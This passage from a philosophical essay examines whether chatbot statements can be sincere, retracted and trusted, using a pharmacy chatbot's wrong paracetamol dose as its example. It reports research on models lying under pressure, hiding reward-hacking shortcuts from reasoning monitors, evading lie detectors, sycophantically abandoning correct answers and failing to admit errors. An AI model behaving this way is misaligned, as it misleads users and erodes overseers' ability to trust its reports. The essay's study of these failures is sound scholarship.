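Suing such a firm would achieve little unless it had assets. Suppose the pharmacy chain transferred its advice service to one and left £10,000 in its account. If the customer won in court, she could collect at most £10,000, and the chain could argue that it was not responsible for the advice. Requiring the firm to hold minimum assets or insurance would protect her more than personhood would. Personhood would also not deter a model that has no interests.

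### What liability tells a listener

Liability can make a chatbot more accurate. Suppose wrong doses will injure five of the chain's customers next year, at £50,000 each, and better testing would prevent four of the injuries for £100,000. If every injured customer sues and wins, preventing those four injuries saves the chain £200,000, so the testing is worthwhile. If only one in five wins, the chain saves £40,000 on average, which is less than the testing costs. Removing the need to prove carelessness should let more of them win. If three in five win, the average saving rises to £120,000 and the testing is worthwhile again.

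A customer who knew which law applies and how often people win could reasonably expect better answers from a chatbot whose owner is liable, but few customers know either. Customers also can't learn much about a particular answer from the threat of a lawsuit. A pharmacist who worries about being sued can answer an easy question and look up a hard one, so his readiness to answer is some evidence that he is right. A pharmacy chain is equally liable for its chatbot's answers about paracetamol and about a rare combination of medicines. Unless the chatbot declines questions it is likely to get wrong, the customer can't tell from the chain's liability which answer to believe.

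Defenders of the assurance view have a further reason to think that liability isn't enough. On Graham's reading of Moran, a listener can believe a speaker because the speaker wouldn't have given her the right to complain unless he had good grounds for what he said. Google gave the publishers and its users no such right. It denied that it had adopted the content of the overviews, and the judges still held it liable. Because a company can be held liable against its will, its liability doesn't show that it was confident in the answer.

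Relying on liability as a reason for trust is also somewhat circular. Under *Hedley Byrne*, an adviser owes a duty only if it is reasonable to rely on him, so a customer can't use the chain's duty to show that it is reasonable to rely on the chatbot. Judges assess whether reliance was reasonable by looking at things like the setting and the warnings, and she would do better to look at those herself.

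Compensation can still make it sensible to act on an answer without believing it. If Air Canada had guaranteed to honour whatever its chatbot wrote about fares, Moffatt could have booked his flight without caring whether the answer was accurate, since he would have got the discount either way. The customer with the paracetamol can't reason like this, because a promise to pay her hospital bill doesn't make it any safer to take sixteen tablets a day.

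## Sincerity

A pharmacist can be held liable for careless advice even if he sincerely believed it. The customer has more reason than the court to care about his sincerity, because she wants to know what a trained pharmacist thinks about the dose and has only his words to go on.

Sincerity means saying only what one believes, and it didn't stop the pharmacist from being wrong. He could also have lied and been correct. Suppose he had held the same false belief but disliked the customer, and had told her to stop at eight tablets a day so that her headache would last. As Putriningrum explains in *The Importance of Sincerity*, the philosopher Bernard Williams treats accuracy as the active work of getting rid of one's false beliefs, and sincerity as a more basic inclination to say what one thinks one believes.

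Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* (1986) describes a way of being insincere without lying. A liar has to pay attention to the truth because he wants his listener to believe something else, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. If the pharmacist had no idea of the interval and firmly said "every three hours" to keep the queue moving, that would be bullshit, even if three hours happened to be right.

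### From what he said to what he knows

The customer infers that the pharmacist believes what he said. From that, she infers that something in his training or his reference books supports it, and that it is probably true. His sincerity justifies the first inference, and his competence justifies the others. Together they let her benefit from evidence that she has never seen and couldn't interpret.

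Knowledge can't make up for a lack of sincerity. Suppose the pharmacist's beliefs about yes-or-no questions are right 98% of the time, but in one answer out of ten he says the opposite of what he believes. His answers are then right about 88% of the time, and most of the wrong ones are lies. Even if he knew everything, he would be right only 90% of the time.

Moran doubts that sincerity gives listeners access to a speaker's beliefs, because people are often confused about what they believe. As Putriningrum reconstructs his account, a sincere speaker shows the listener what she takes responsibility for. That alone would count her as sincere when she says things she disbelieves but is ready to defend, so Moran adds that she must not be consciously holding back her real belief. Someone who teases a nephew by claiming to have seen a ghost fails this condition because she has to suppress the honest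 answer. Putriningrum objects that a person who speaks spontaneously may not have thought about what she is committing herself to, so her sincerity doesn't guarantee commitment either. This objection is fair for blurted remarks but weaker for a pharmacist answering a question at work.

If Butlin and Viebahn are right that nobody can sanction a chatbot, Moran's kind of sincerity is out of its reach. The ordinary kind asks for less. A model would need something that works as a belief, and its statements would have to track it. (Listeners can also learn from a speaker who doesn't believe what she says, as Stella's class did, but then something other than sincerity has to keep her words in line with the facts.)

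### Whether chatbots are bullshitters

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater opened the debate in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They object to calling a chatbot's false statements "hallucinations" because the word suggests that the model normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it. The same process produces true and false sentences, and they argue that its aim is text that looks like human writing. They call speech without concern for truth "soft bullshit", and "hard bullshit" if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They think ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, and that whether it produces hard bullshit depends on whether it can have intentions.

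The argument infers a model's indifference to truth from what engineers trained it to do. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reject a similar inference by the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who wrote that a bare model doesn't really know anything because all it does is predict sequences. They reply that a system can track the truth as a means to some other goal. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and they still track the truth in some domains, some of the time. Likewise, a model that has to predict the next word of a pharmacology textbook may do better if it keeps track of which doses are right. This reply shows that indifference doesn't follow from the training goal, though models might still be indifferent.

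Nor does it settle the matter that engineers go on to train chatbots for correctness, because graders also reward answers that merely please them. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues propose a way to measure the result. Their index is

1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between how likely a model takes a claim to be and whether it asserts the claim. An honest speaker has an r near 1 and a consistent liar an r near −1, so both score close to 0. A speaker who would say the same thing whatever he believed has an r of 0 and scores 1. Liang and colleagues found that training on human ratings made models score worse. If they are right, Hicks and his co-authors described the danger well but put it in the wrong place, since the indifference comes partly from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The index also assumes that models have beliefs for their statements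 to ignore.

### Looking for beliefs inside a model

According to *Are language models rational?* (2024), a model needs more than correct answers to have beliefs, because a state counts as a belief only if truth is the standard it has to meet. The paper adds this requirement to a simpler argument, that a model can answer that Paris is the capital of France, so it knows this, and knowledge is a kind of belief. The requirement is sensible, since an atlas also gives Paris as the capital of France and nobody thinks an atlas has beliefs.

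Another approach is to judge belief by behaviour. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's proposal that a model believes a claim if it consistently outputs that claim, or similar ones, when asked directly. This is easy to test but doesn't help much with sincerity, because a model that told everyone the same lie would count as sincerely believing it.

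Herrmann and Levinstein therefore want to look inside. With people, an economist can offer a dollar if it rains or a dollar if it doesn't, and see which bet they take. A model can't collect the dollar and may not want it. But researchers can see every number in a model as it processes a sentence, and they can train a probe, a small separate program that takes some of those numbers and predicts whether the model treats the sentence as true. It is a bit like inferring from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for deciding whether a probe has found anything like a belief:

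- **Accuracy.** The readings are mostly right about things the model ought to know.
- **Coherence.** They fit together, so a model that reads as believing "Paris is in France" also reads as disbelieving "Paris is not in France".
- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading works for cities, numbers and job applicants.
- **Use.** The model relies on the state when it produces text. If researchers flip its reading for "umbrellas help keep people dry", it should start giving worse advice about what to take out in the rain.

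All four criteria come in degrees, and none is enough by itself. One early probe was over 80% accurate on common facts, but its test sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. Many other properties, such as being easy to verify online, go along with truth on any list of settled facts. A probe that detected ease of verification instead of truth would do well on the paracetamol limit and could fail on a rare combination of medicines. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) has since drawn on similar criteria to test probes. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may have no state that meets all four criteria. If so, they think it wouldn't be very useful to say that models have beliefs.

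### Actors and lie detectors

Role-play is a good test of sincerity because a model told to be Aristotle will fluently deny things it otherwise gets right. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) asked whether a role changes only the model's words or also its internal readings. They gave models the personas of historical figures and probed them on claims those figures would have accepted, such as that the "luminiferous aether" transmits light. On their scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

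Training Meta's model Llama 3.3 70B on answers written in character moved these old falsehoods only 0.05 towards the true end. When researchers challenged the claims, the model stood by them 14% of the time. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model malicious much more broadly. In a version of Llama trained this way, falsehoods about historical evil, such as denials of atrocities, moved 0.28 towards the true end, and the model stood by its false claims 56% of the time. This model is closer to sincerely believing its false claims than the first, which resembles an actor playing a part.

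These results depend on the probes measuring truth, and there is reason to doubt that they do. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models, some from the ordinary assistant and some from personas such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. By this definition, an actor speaking a false line is lying, as they more or less admit, but they point out that users see the same falsehood whether or not the model is playing a role.

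Von Klinski and colleagues then tested eight earlier probes by how often each ranked a true answer above a false one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Most scored between 0.86 and 0.94 at first. But a probe could have reached that score by detecting which answers followed an instruction to play a flat-earther. When they put the true answers after the same instruction, the score of one probe, which relies on asking the model "Did you lie?", fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

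A further test used questions where a true answer can be disobedient and a false one obedient. For example, when the model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets, "(13)" is correct but disobeys the instruction, while "[11]" obeys it but is wrong. Every earlier probe scored below chance on questions like this except one, which had been getting ordinary answers backwards. Many of the probes had learned to detect obedience, which usually goes along with truth in a well-behaved assistant.

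This weakens the study by Sturgeon and colleagues, who trained their probes on similar lists of simple facts and acknowledge that a probe may track something like coherence rather than truth. But their main finding has some independent support. Von Klinski and colleagues built a new probe whose training included questions where the instructions demanded the wrong answer. It scored 0.98 on the personas, and 0.98 again when true and false answers followed the same instruction. So the models seem to keep some distinction between true and false while playing a part, which is roughly what the first condition for sincerity requires. Von Klinski and colleagues expect that other misleading properties remain to be found, and they tested no model with more than 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so their probe may fail elsewhere.

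### Lying under pressure

Researchers can test the second condition, that statements track beliefs, without probes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes and that the speaker intends someone to accept as true. Each of its more than 1,500 examples includes a prompt that gives the model a reason to say something false. The test also asks the model the same question neutrally three times, and adds two related questions for yes-or-no claims. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A second model then extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares the claims.

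One of their examples is the American poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. A model that gives this figure when asked neutrally but writes 4% under pressure has lied. One that consistently gives 4% is only mistaken, and one that gives a different figure each time has no belief to contradict.

Among the ten models with listed rates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in the smallest share of examples (27%) and Grok 2 in the largest (63%). No model was openly honest in more than 46% of cases, because models also evaded the question or had no consistent belief. Companies have replaced these early-2025 models, so the rates don't describe current chatbots, but the pattern across 27 models may last longer. Models trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60).

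"Lie" is a harsh word for some of these responses. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure, which include requests to write disinformation and to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. A user who asks for a false press release knows it is false, so the model hasn't deceived that user, any more than a ghostwriter deceives a client. Ren and colleagues say they built the intent to mislead into the scenarios and didn't check for it separately. The overall rates therefore probably overstate how often those models would have deceived their own users.

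In one kind of pressure, close to the customer's situation, the deployer privately gives the model facts and encourages it to tell the user something different. For example, the pharmacy chain might have told its chatbot about a contaminated batch of tablets and asked it to reassure anyone who enquired. If the chatbot then wrote that the tablets were fine, the customer could justifiably call that a lie and blame the chain for it.

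To find out whether the original sentence about paracetamol was a lie, the chain could ask its chatbot, in neutral wording, how often an adult can take two tablets and then how many tablets an adult can take in a day. I would not be surprised if the chatbot answered "every three hours" and then "eight". These answers conflict, so by the standard that Ren and colleagues use, the chatbot would have no consistent belief about the dose. Its sentence would then be neither sincere nor a lie, and "bullshit" would be the best fit among the terms philosophers have offered.

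### Honesty rules and honesty training

AI companies can reply that they train their models to be honest. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, instructs them not to tell even white lies. Its honesty rules cover sincere assertions but not performative ones, such as a persuasive essay a user has requested. OpenAI's Model Spec also instructs its models not to lie. If such rules work, the customer can infer what the chatbot holds true from what it says, much as she does with the pharmacist, and it may not matter to her that the pharmacist is honest by character and the chatbot by training.

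Some evidence suggests that a company's choices affect how honest its models are. Ren and colleagues conclude that honesty depends more on design and fine-tuning than on a model's general ability. They also found that models whose choices favoured honest outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet, lied less. An added instruction to be honest raised the honesty scores of two older Llama models by 12 and 9 percentage points, and adjusting the models' internal states raised them by 7 and 13, but the models still lied often with either method.

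The harder problem is that engineers can reward only the honesty they can detect. Google ran into this by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for taking shortcuts, or getting a high score without properly doing the task, had been reaching the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures from a small run that was not part of any production model, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

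Mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61% over the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs in the solutions, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention shortcuts less. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

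Pharmacy staff in the English focus groups similarly said that blame kept people from reporting mistakes. Although a model's reasoning isn't addressed to customers, engineers look to it for candour, and the penalty made it less candid without making the work any more honest. Reasoning can also become misleading without a penalty aimed at it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models that learned to cheat while their reasoning presented a genuine solution. This happened when training included a penalty for straying too far from the original model, perhaps because the original would have described an honest solution.

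Lie detectors might let engineers reward honesty more directly, but *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that models trained this way may learn to evade the detector, especially if it misses many lies. Detectors that track obedience rather than truth seem poorly suited to this training. Honesty training is therefore a partial counterpart of sincerity. It can make a model's statements match its beliefs more often, but customers can't tell how often, and the company can't tell with much confidence.

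### What models say about themselves

People treat only some of a chatbot's statements as sincere. *The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2025) starts from Edward Craig and Miranda Fricker's distinction between an informant and a mere source of information. People argue with chatbots and resent them for being evasive, which nobody does with a thermometer. They also take "You're right, I was mistaken" as a real correction. But when a chatbot writes that it finds a problem interesting, the same people tend to say that it is "just saying that".

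Petruzella objects to the usual defence, that the chatbot picked up such phrases from human writing, because it picked up the date of the Battle of Hastings the same way. His second point, which is hard to answer, is that people take a chatbot's denial of feelings at face value but attribute any claim to have them to training, although training shapes both.

Petruzella's broader complaint is less convincing. He thinks the best objection to it is that historians' evidence reached the model through their writing, whereas text about human feelings gives a model no access to feelings of its own. He answers that nobody can trace how pain reaches human reports of it either, and that the real reason we trust a model's factual answers is that we can check them. But that is a good reason to treat factual answers differently from reports of feelings. A customer who believes a chatbot about history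 because it has usually been right about history doesn't need it to be sincere, but she has only its sincerity to rely on if she believes what it says about its feelings.

Petruzella's case is stronger for self-reports that researchers can test. Engineers already treat a model's "I'm uncertain" as data. After OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered under pressure, Ren and colleagues removed the pressure and asked it, in effect, whether it had lied. Its answers matched their own verdict in 84% of the clear cases. So a model's statements about itself can be informative, at least about what it has just done.

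In Google's run, engineers could catch the mismatch between the model's reasoning and its conduct because they could compare the reasoning with its solutions. They wouldn't know what to compare with a report of interest or enjoyment. Training makes this worse because, as Petruzella says, if a company trains a model to deny having feelings, to claim them or to express uncertainty, each answer may reflect only the training. He calls this the credibility trap.

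## Retraction

A sincere pharmacist who discovers that he told a customer the wrong dose will want to retract what he said. The philosopher John MacFarlane says that retracting an assertion makes it "null and void". But if the customer has already swallowed the tablets, the retraction can't undo that. In *Undoing things with words*, Caponetto (2018) distinguishes the conventional effects of words, which a speaker can undo, from what the words have already caused, which he can't.

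Putting a false statement right therefore involves four acts:

1. recognising the error;
2. withdrawing the commitment;
3. telling the people who relied on it;
4. not repeating it.

Philosophers usually mean the second act when they write about retraction, and they disagree about when a speaker has to perform it. *How to Dispel the Asymmetry Concerning Retraction* quotes MacFarlane's example of Joey, who at ten likes fish sticks and says they are tasty, but by twenty no longer likes them. If taste is relative in the way MacFarlane proposes, Joey now has to take back what he said. Kneer and Marsili review the experiments on this in *The truth about assertion and retraction* and conclude that people don't expect speakers to retract a statement just because it is false. If they are right, the pharmacist's duty to correct the dose comes more from the danger to the customer and the rules of his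 profession than from the rules of assertion.

A speaker can also withdraw a claim without thinking it false. In a case from *Retraction and Testimonial Justification*, Zane, an environmental scientist, tells a newspaper that pollution from Kemco's paint factory killed the trout in a lake. Years later he wants a job at Kemco, so he retracts the statement without denying it or giving a reason. His former colleague Athavi, who had believed him, knows why he retracted it. She can no longer hold him to the claim, but she has as much reason to believe it as before.

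The case is a strong objection to Moran's version of the assurance view. If Athavi's belief were justified by Zane's responsibility for the claim, it should have lost its justification when he gave up that responsibility. An assurance theorist could reply that she now relies instead on the evidence that a competent scientist once made the claim. But then she has lost one justification and gained no new evidence, so it is hard to see why her belief is no weaker. The case also matters for chatbots, because it shows that a listener learns something about a claim from its retraction only if the speaker's reason for retracting it bears on whether it is true.

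### Taking back the wrong dose

Suppose the pharmacist opens a reference book an hour after the customer leaves and sees that he told her to take twice the daily limit. Reaching her may be the hardest part, because she paid in cash and he doesn't have her number. If he reaches her, he can withdraw the advice and warn her to stop in one phone call. He is also unlikely to repeat the mistake with other customers, since he will remember it with some embarrassment.

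The chatbot doesn't go back over its answer afterwards, so the customer has to read the leaflet herself and tell it that the limit is eight tablets a day. The chatbot then apologises and uses the correct limit, but only for the rest of that conversation. Löhr imagines a chatbot that gets the time of a film wrong and replies, "I promise to be more careful about the time in the future." A chatbot can't keep that promise if it has no memory of the conversation.

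Kukla's *The Ethics of Retraction* explains that we apologise to someone in particular but retract a statement for everybody. A speaker who takes back a claim with one person and keeps making it to others hasn't retracted it. By that standard, the chatbot's reply is at most an apology.

Kukla also holds that only the original speaker can retract a statement. If the pharmacy chain speaks through its chatbot, the chain can retract what the chatbot said about the dose. If nobody asserted it, the chain can only announce that the sentence never counted as advice, which Caponetto calls annulment. The customer needn't care whether the chain retracts or annuls, as long as she hears about it. Kukla thinks a retraction succeeds only if people hear and accept it.

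### Admitting a mistake unprompted

The customer would have been safer if the chatbot had noticed the error itself. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) tested whether three small open models take back wrong answers without being challenged. They used only mistakes that the model could recognise. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton when asked for a politician born in New York City, yet answer correctly when asked separately where she was born. Yang and Jia then gave the model the original question with its wrong answer and let it continue writing.

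The models rarely retracted a wrong answer unprompted. The retraction rate ranged from 1.5% of wrong answers on one set of questions to 26% on another. Between 77% and 99% of the answers they did retract were wrong, so their retractions were worth heeding.

To find out why retraction was rare, Yang and Jia trained probes of the kind researchers use to look for beliefs. The probes couldn't reliably distinguish the models' wrong answers from their right ones, but they predicted quite well which answers a model would take back. When Yang and Jia shifted a model's internal state towards "incorrect", it retracted more than 70% of all its answers, including right ones. Shifting the state towards "correct" nearly eliminated retractions. So the models mostly failed at the first of the four acts. They had the knowledge to expose the mistake but didn't use it while answering.

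Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer and often correct themselves along the way. But a model can also make a long attempt at a problem, fail, and not report the failure. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained one small model 20 times by the same procedure on an arithmetic puzzle, with a reward that depended only on solving the puzzle. The 20 models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures.

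Even tiny differences in how the computer rounded its calculations could put the rate at which models admitted their errors anywhere from 19% to 85%. Feng and colleagues can't tell whether a silent model missed its error or noticed it and didn't report it. They saw similar variation in larger models, although those models also varied more in their ability to solve the puzzles. If the same thing happens in commercial training, a company could replace a model with a version that scores just as well but is much less likely to admit its errors.

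### Giving way when challenged

When a user objects, models can instead retract too readily. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) describes an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which models reversed about 46% of their answers after being asked "are you sure?", and their accuracy fell by 17% on average.

A retraction that anyone can get by pushing carries no information. How far it should change the customer's mind depends on a ratio like the one Goldman used for experts who agree:

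P(chatbot retracts | claim is false) / P(chatbot retracts | claim is true).

Suppose a user thinks a chatbot's answer is 80% likely to be true, and the chatbot retracts it when she challenges it. If the chatbot retracts whenever anyone objects, she should still think the answer 80% likely to be true, because it would have retracted a true answer too. If it retracts 60% of false claims and only 5% of true ones when challenged, a retraction is 12 times as likely when the answer is false, and she should now think the answer 75% likely to be false.

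A chatbot that backs down too easily is also dangerous when its first answer is correct. A customer with a bad headache could keep objecting to the correct limit of eight tablets until the chatbot allowed her more. Kukla makes the related point that people's commitments would mean nothing if they could take everything back at will.

Real models usually fall somewhere in between. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) gave four small open models multiple-choice questions and answered each reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One of them, Qwen3-4B, first got 66% of 1,000 questions right. With room for a full reply to the challenge, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers (about 90) and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones (about 147). Leaving aside switches from one wrong answer to another, 62% of its switches were improvements. When Lee cut the reply to 96 tokens (words or pieces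 of words), the model abandoned about 55 right answers and corrected 42 wrong ones.

*Not One Belief* (2026) reports a worse result for conversational question answering: empty challenges made models drop correct answers but didn't lead them to fix wrong ones. The kind of question may explain some of the difference. A model with room to reason can rework a physics problem and find its mistake, but it has little to rework when it has imperfectly recalled a dosing interval. If so, the paracetamol customer should put little weight on a retraction she got by asking "are you sure?" and rather more on one that came after she quoted the leaflet, although by then she already has the answer from the leaflet.

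An apology can be even less informative than a change of answer. Another of Lee's models, OLMo-2 7B, opened 80% of its full replies with a concession such as "You're right" or "I apologize", but it abandoned only about 20% of its correct answers. A customer who read only the first line would often think the chatbot had withdrawn a claim that it was about to repeat.

Commercial models differ in whether they reconsider or just give in when a user objects. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 short exchanges with eleven of them, comparing each exchange that contained an objection with an identical one that didn't. Six of the models also did an arithmetic task with known answers. When a user expressed the opposite view fairly confidently, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, by 51 percentage points, mainly because it redid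 the calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, by about 16 points, and usually showed no new working. In that test, a retraction from Haiku was therefore slight evidence for its first answer.

Whether a model changes its answer also depends on how the user objects. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 points more often when the user stated an opposing opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly questioned the answer. A company that tested only one kind of objection could easily overestimate how firm its model is.

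In at least one setting, the best recent models hardly give way to pressure. In *TrussTutor-Bench*, Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models 200 problems about the forces in trusses, the frameworks of bars that hold up roofs and bridges. They then showed each model a correct solution from a simulated student, who insisted the solution was wrong because friends, a professor and the answer key all disagreed with it. On problems that the model had solved itself, Gemini 4 Argon rejected the correct solution 1.6% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 25.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash 50%.

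All thirteen models located at least 90% of the errors that the researchers had planted in other solutions, so the firmest ones weren't simply approving everything. The test is limited, though, because the models were defending a student's work, not their own earlier answers. The researchers also didn't ask them about the same correct work in a neutral way, so some of the rejections may have had nothing to do with pressure. A professor and an answer key are also better grounds for doubt than a bare "are you sure?", so a tutor could sensibly recheck the calculation, as long as she didn't then report a mistake that wasn't there.

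### What a provider can do

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, argues that the power to correct outputs belongs to the whole arrangement of a model and any records, tools and human reviewers connected to it. The arrangement needs access to the relevant facts and a way to detect that an output conflicts with them to have what he calls corrective control. The check must also not repeat the original error, the warning must be specific enough to act on, and something must change as a result. A thermometer with a separate monitor that correctly reports a fault meets every condition but the last if everyone ignores the alerts.

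The pharmacy chain's thumbs-down button fails at an earlier step, because a click doesn't show what was wrong with the answer. Having a second copy of the same model check the answer might be no better, since it could easily get the same dose wrong. A staff pharmacist who reads complaints, looks up the dose and has the authority to get the answer changed would give the chain corrective control over that question.

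Several changes could then stop the chatbot from repeating the error. Reynolds notes that saved memory can carry a correction into later sessions. But if the memory belongs to one customer's account, it protects only her, and a chatbot that accepts corrections too easily might save a false one. Connecting the chatbot to a current table of doses would help the next customer immediately, if it consults the table. Retraining can fix the model itself, though Feng and colleagues' results suggest that the company should check afterwards whether the new version still admits its failures.

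The company can also withdraw a version. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering, and explained the decision in a public post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The post described a general fault, so someone who had already acted on a flattering answer still had to work out whether that answer was wrong. A court order to stop making a claim, like the Munich injunction against Google, can have the same limitation because it is aimed at future readers.

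The chain may be better able than the pharmacist to warn people who relied on the wrong dose. He has to remember whom he spoke to, but if the chain keeps transcripts, it can search them and write to every customer who was logged in. The search would have to catch different wordings of the same mistake, such as "two every three hours" and "up to sixteen a day". The chain's own interest is probably a bigger obstacle, because in warning ten thousand customers about a dangerous dose, it would also be telling any who were harmed that they may have a claim.

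### Retracted papers and corrected beliefs

Newspapers and journals have been correcting themselves in public for much longer. A newspaper prints its correction in a later issue, which people who read the original story may never see. A journal normally attaches a retraction notice to the article, so anyone who looks it up afterwards can find both. This is close to what Kukla asks for, because the journal withdraws the article for everybody. But the notice doesn't reach people who rely on an old copy or on their memory.

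A language model can be in the same position as those people if a journal retracts an article after the model is trained. Reynolds also expects training on text to preserve general patterns better than the source and current status of a particular record. A model could therefore learn a finding from a paper, and from the many articles that repeated it, without learning that the journal later retracted the paper.

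Thelwall and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, using 217 widely discussed articles that journals had retracted or that had other serious problems. They asked GPT-4o mini to assess the quality of each article 30 times. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the articles got fairly high scores. They also asked the model whether 61 claims from retracted articles were true, and about two-thirds of its answers were positive. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and a chatbot that looks articles up may do better, though Reynolds notes that it will get an out-of-date record if its index is out of date.

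People don't always absorb a correction either, even when they remember it. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, gave participants a series of reports about a warehouse fire. Participants first read that a closet contained paint and gas cylinders, and later read a correction that the closet had been empty. Many still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire. Unlike Athavi, who was entitled to go on believing Zane because Zane's retraction had nothing to do with the truth, these participants had no good reason to keep relying on what had been corrected.

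The correction worked better when it gave participants another cause for the fire. Likewise, a letter to the pharmacy's customers might work better if it gave the right interval and explained how the chatbot got it wrong than if it only told them to disregard the earlier advice.

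## Deference in practice

In the paracetamol case, the customer believed the chatbot. If the pharmacy chain's customers had doubted the wrong dose and read the leaflet, the chain would have nobody to warn. Experiments can show how often people believe real models, and whether they believe them as readily when the models are wrong.

### Following good advice and resisting bad advice

Deference is appropriate when people follow a source that is right and resist it when it is wrong. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measure this with two rates that Schemmer and colleagues devised. A person first answers a question alone, then sees the advice and may change her answer. The rates are

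adoption = times she switched to the advice / times she was wrong and the advice was right,

resistance = times she kept her answer / times she was right and the advice was wrong.

Someone who copies everything scores 100% for adoption and 0% for resistance. Someone who never listens scores the reverse.

Many studies instead ask people how much they trust a chatbot, but an average trust rating can't show whether they trust it at the right times. Suppose Anna and Ben each disagree with a chatbot 20 times. The chatbot is right 10 times, and they are right the other 10. Both follow it 10 times and rate their trust in it 4 out of 7. But Anna follows it only when it is right, and Ben only when it is wrong, so she scores 100% on both rates and he scores 0%.

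Satisfaction is also a poor measure of accuracy. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to chatbots that companies and public bodies offer. In one experiment it describes, people choosing a car found an AI search tool more satisfying than ordinary search even when the AI tool led them to less accurate decisions.

The two rates don't quite apply to the customer with the paracetamol, because she had no answer of her own to keep. She could have resisted the chatbot only by deciding that she still didn't know the dose and looking it up elsewhere.

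### From algorithm aversion to cognitive surrender

In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey used the term "algorithm aversion" for their finding that people often stop using an algorithm after they see it make a mistake. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported "algorithm appreciation", a preference for an algorithm's judgment over a person's. The results are compatible if people start out trusting algorithms and lose that trust when they see errors. Chatbot users often don't notice errors, because a wrong dosing interval looks just like a right one.

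Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, recall both results and describe cognitive surrender, their term for adopting a model's answer with little scrutiny. They used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

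In the first experiment, 359 people each tried seven such puzzles, and 238 of them could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation each time. Participants with access opened the chat for just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right answers 93% of the time and wrong ones 80%.

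The 80% exaggerates how far the chatbot misled people, because many of them would have reached the same wrong answer alone. Overall accuracy is a fairer measure. Participants without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, a large difference by statistical convention (Cohen's *h* = 0.81). So wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, and right advice raised it by about 25.

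People did slightly better with a chatbot that was wrong half the time than with no chatbot at all. Their accuracy was 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, which averages to about 51%, compared with 45.8% for people working alone. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and these figures support that. The effect on confidence is more worrying. Access to the chatbot raised participants' average confidence from 65% to 77%, and their confidence did not reliably fall as the chatbot gave them more wrong answers.

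### Saying "I don't know"

The customer's situation is closer to the experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline to answer. They chose a model that got almost all of these details wrong, so that nobody could explain deference to it as sensible use of a reliable tool.

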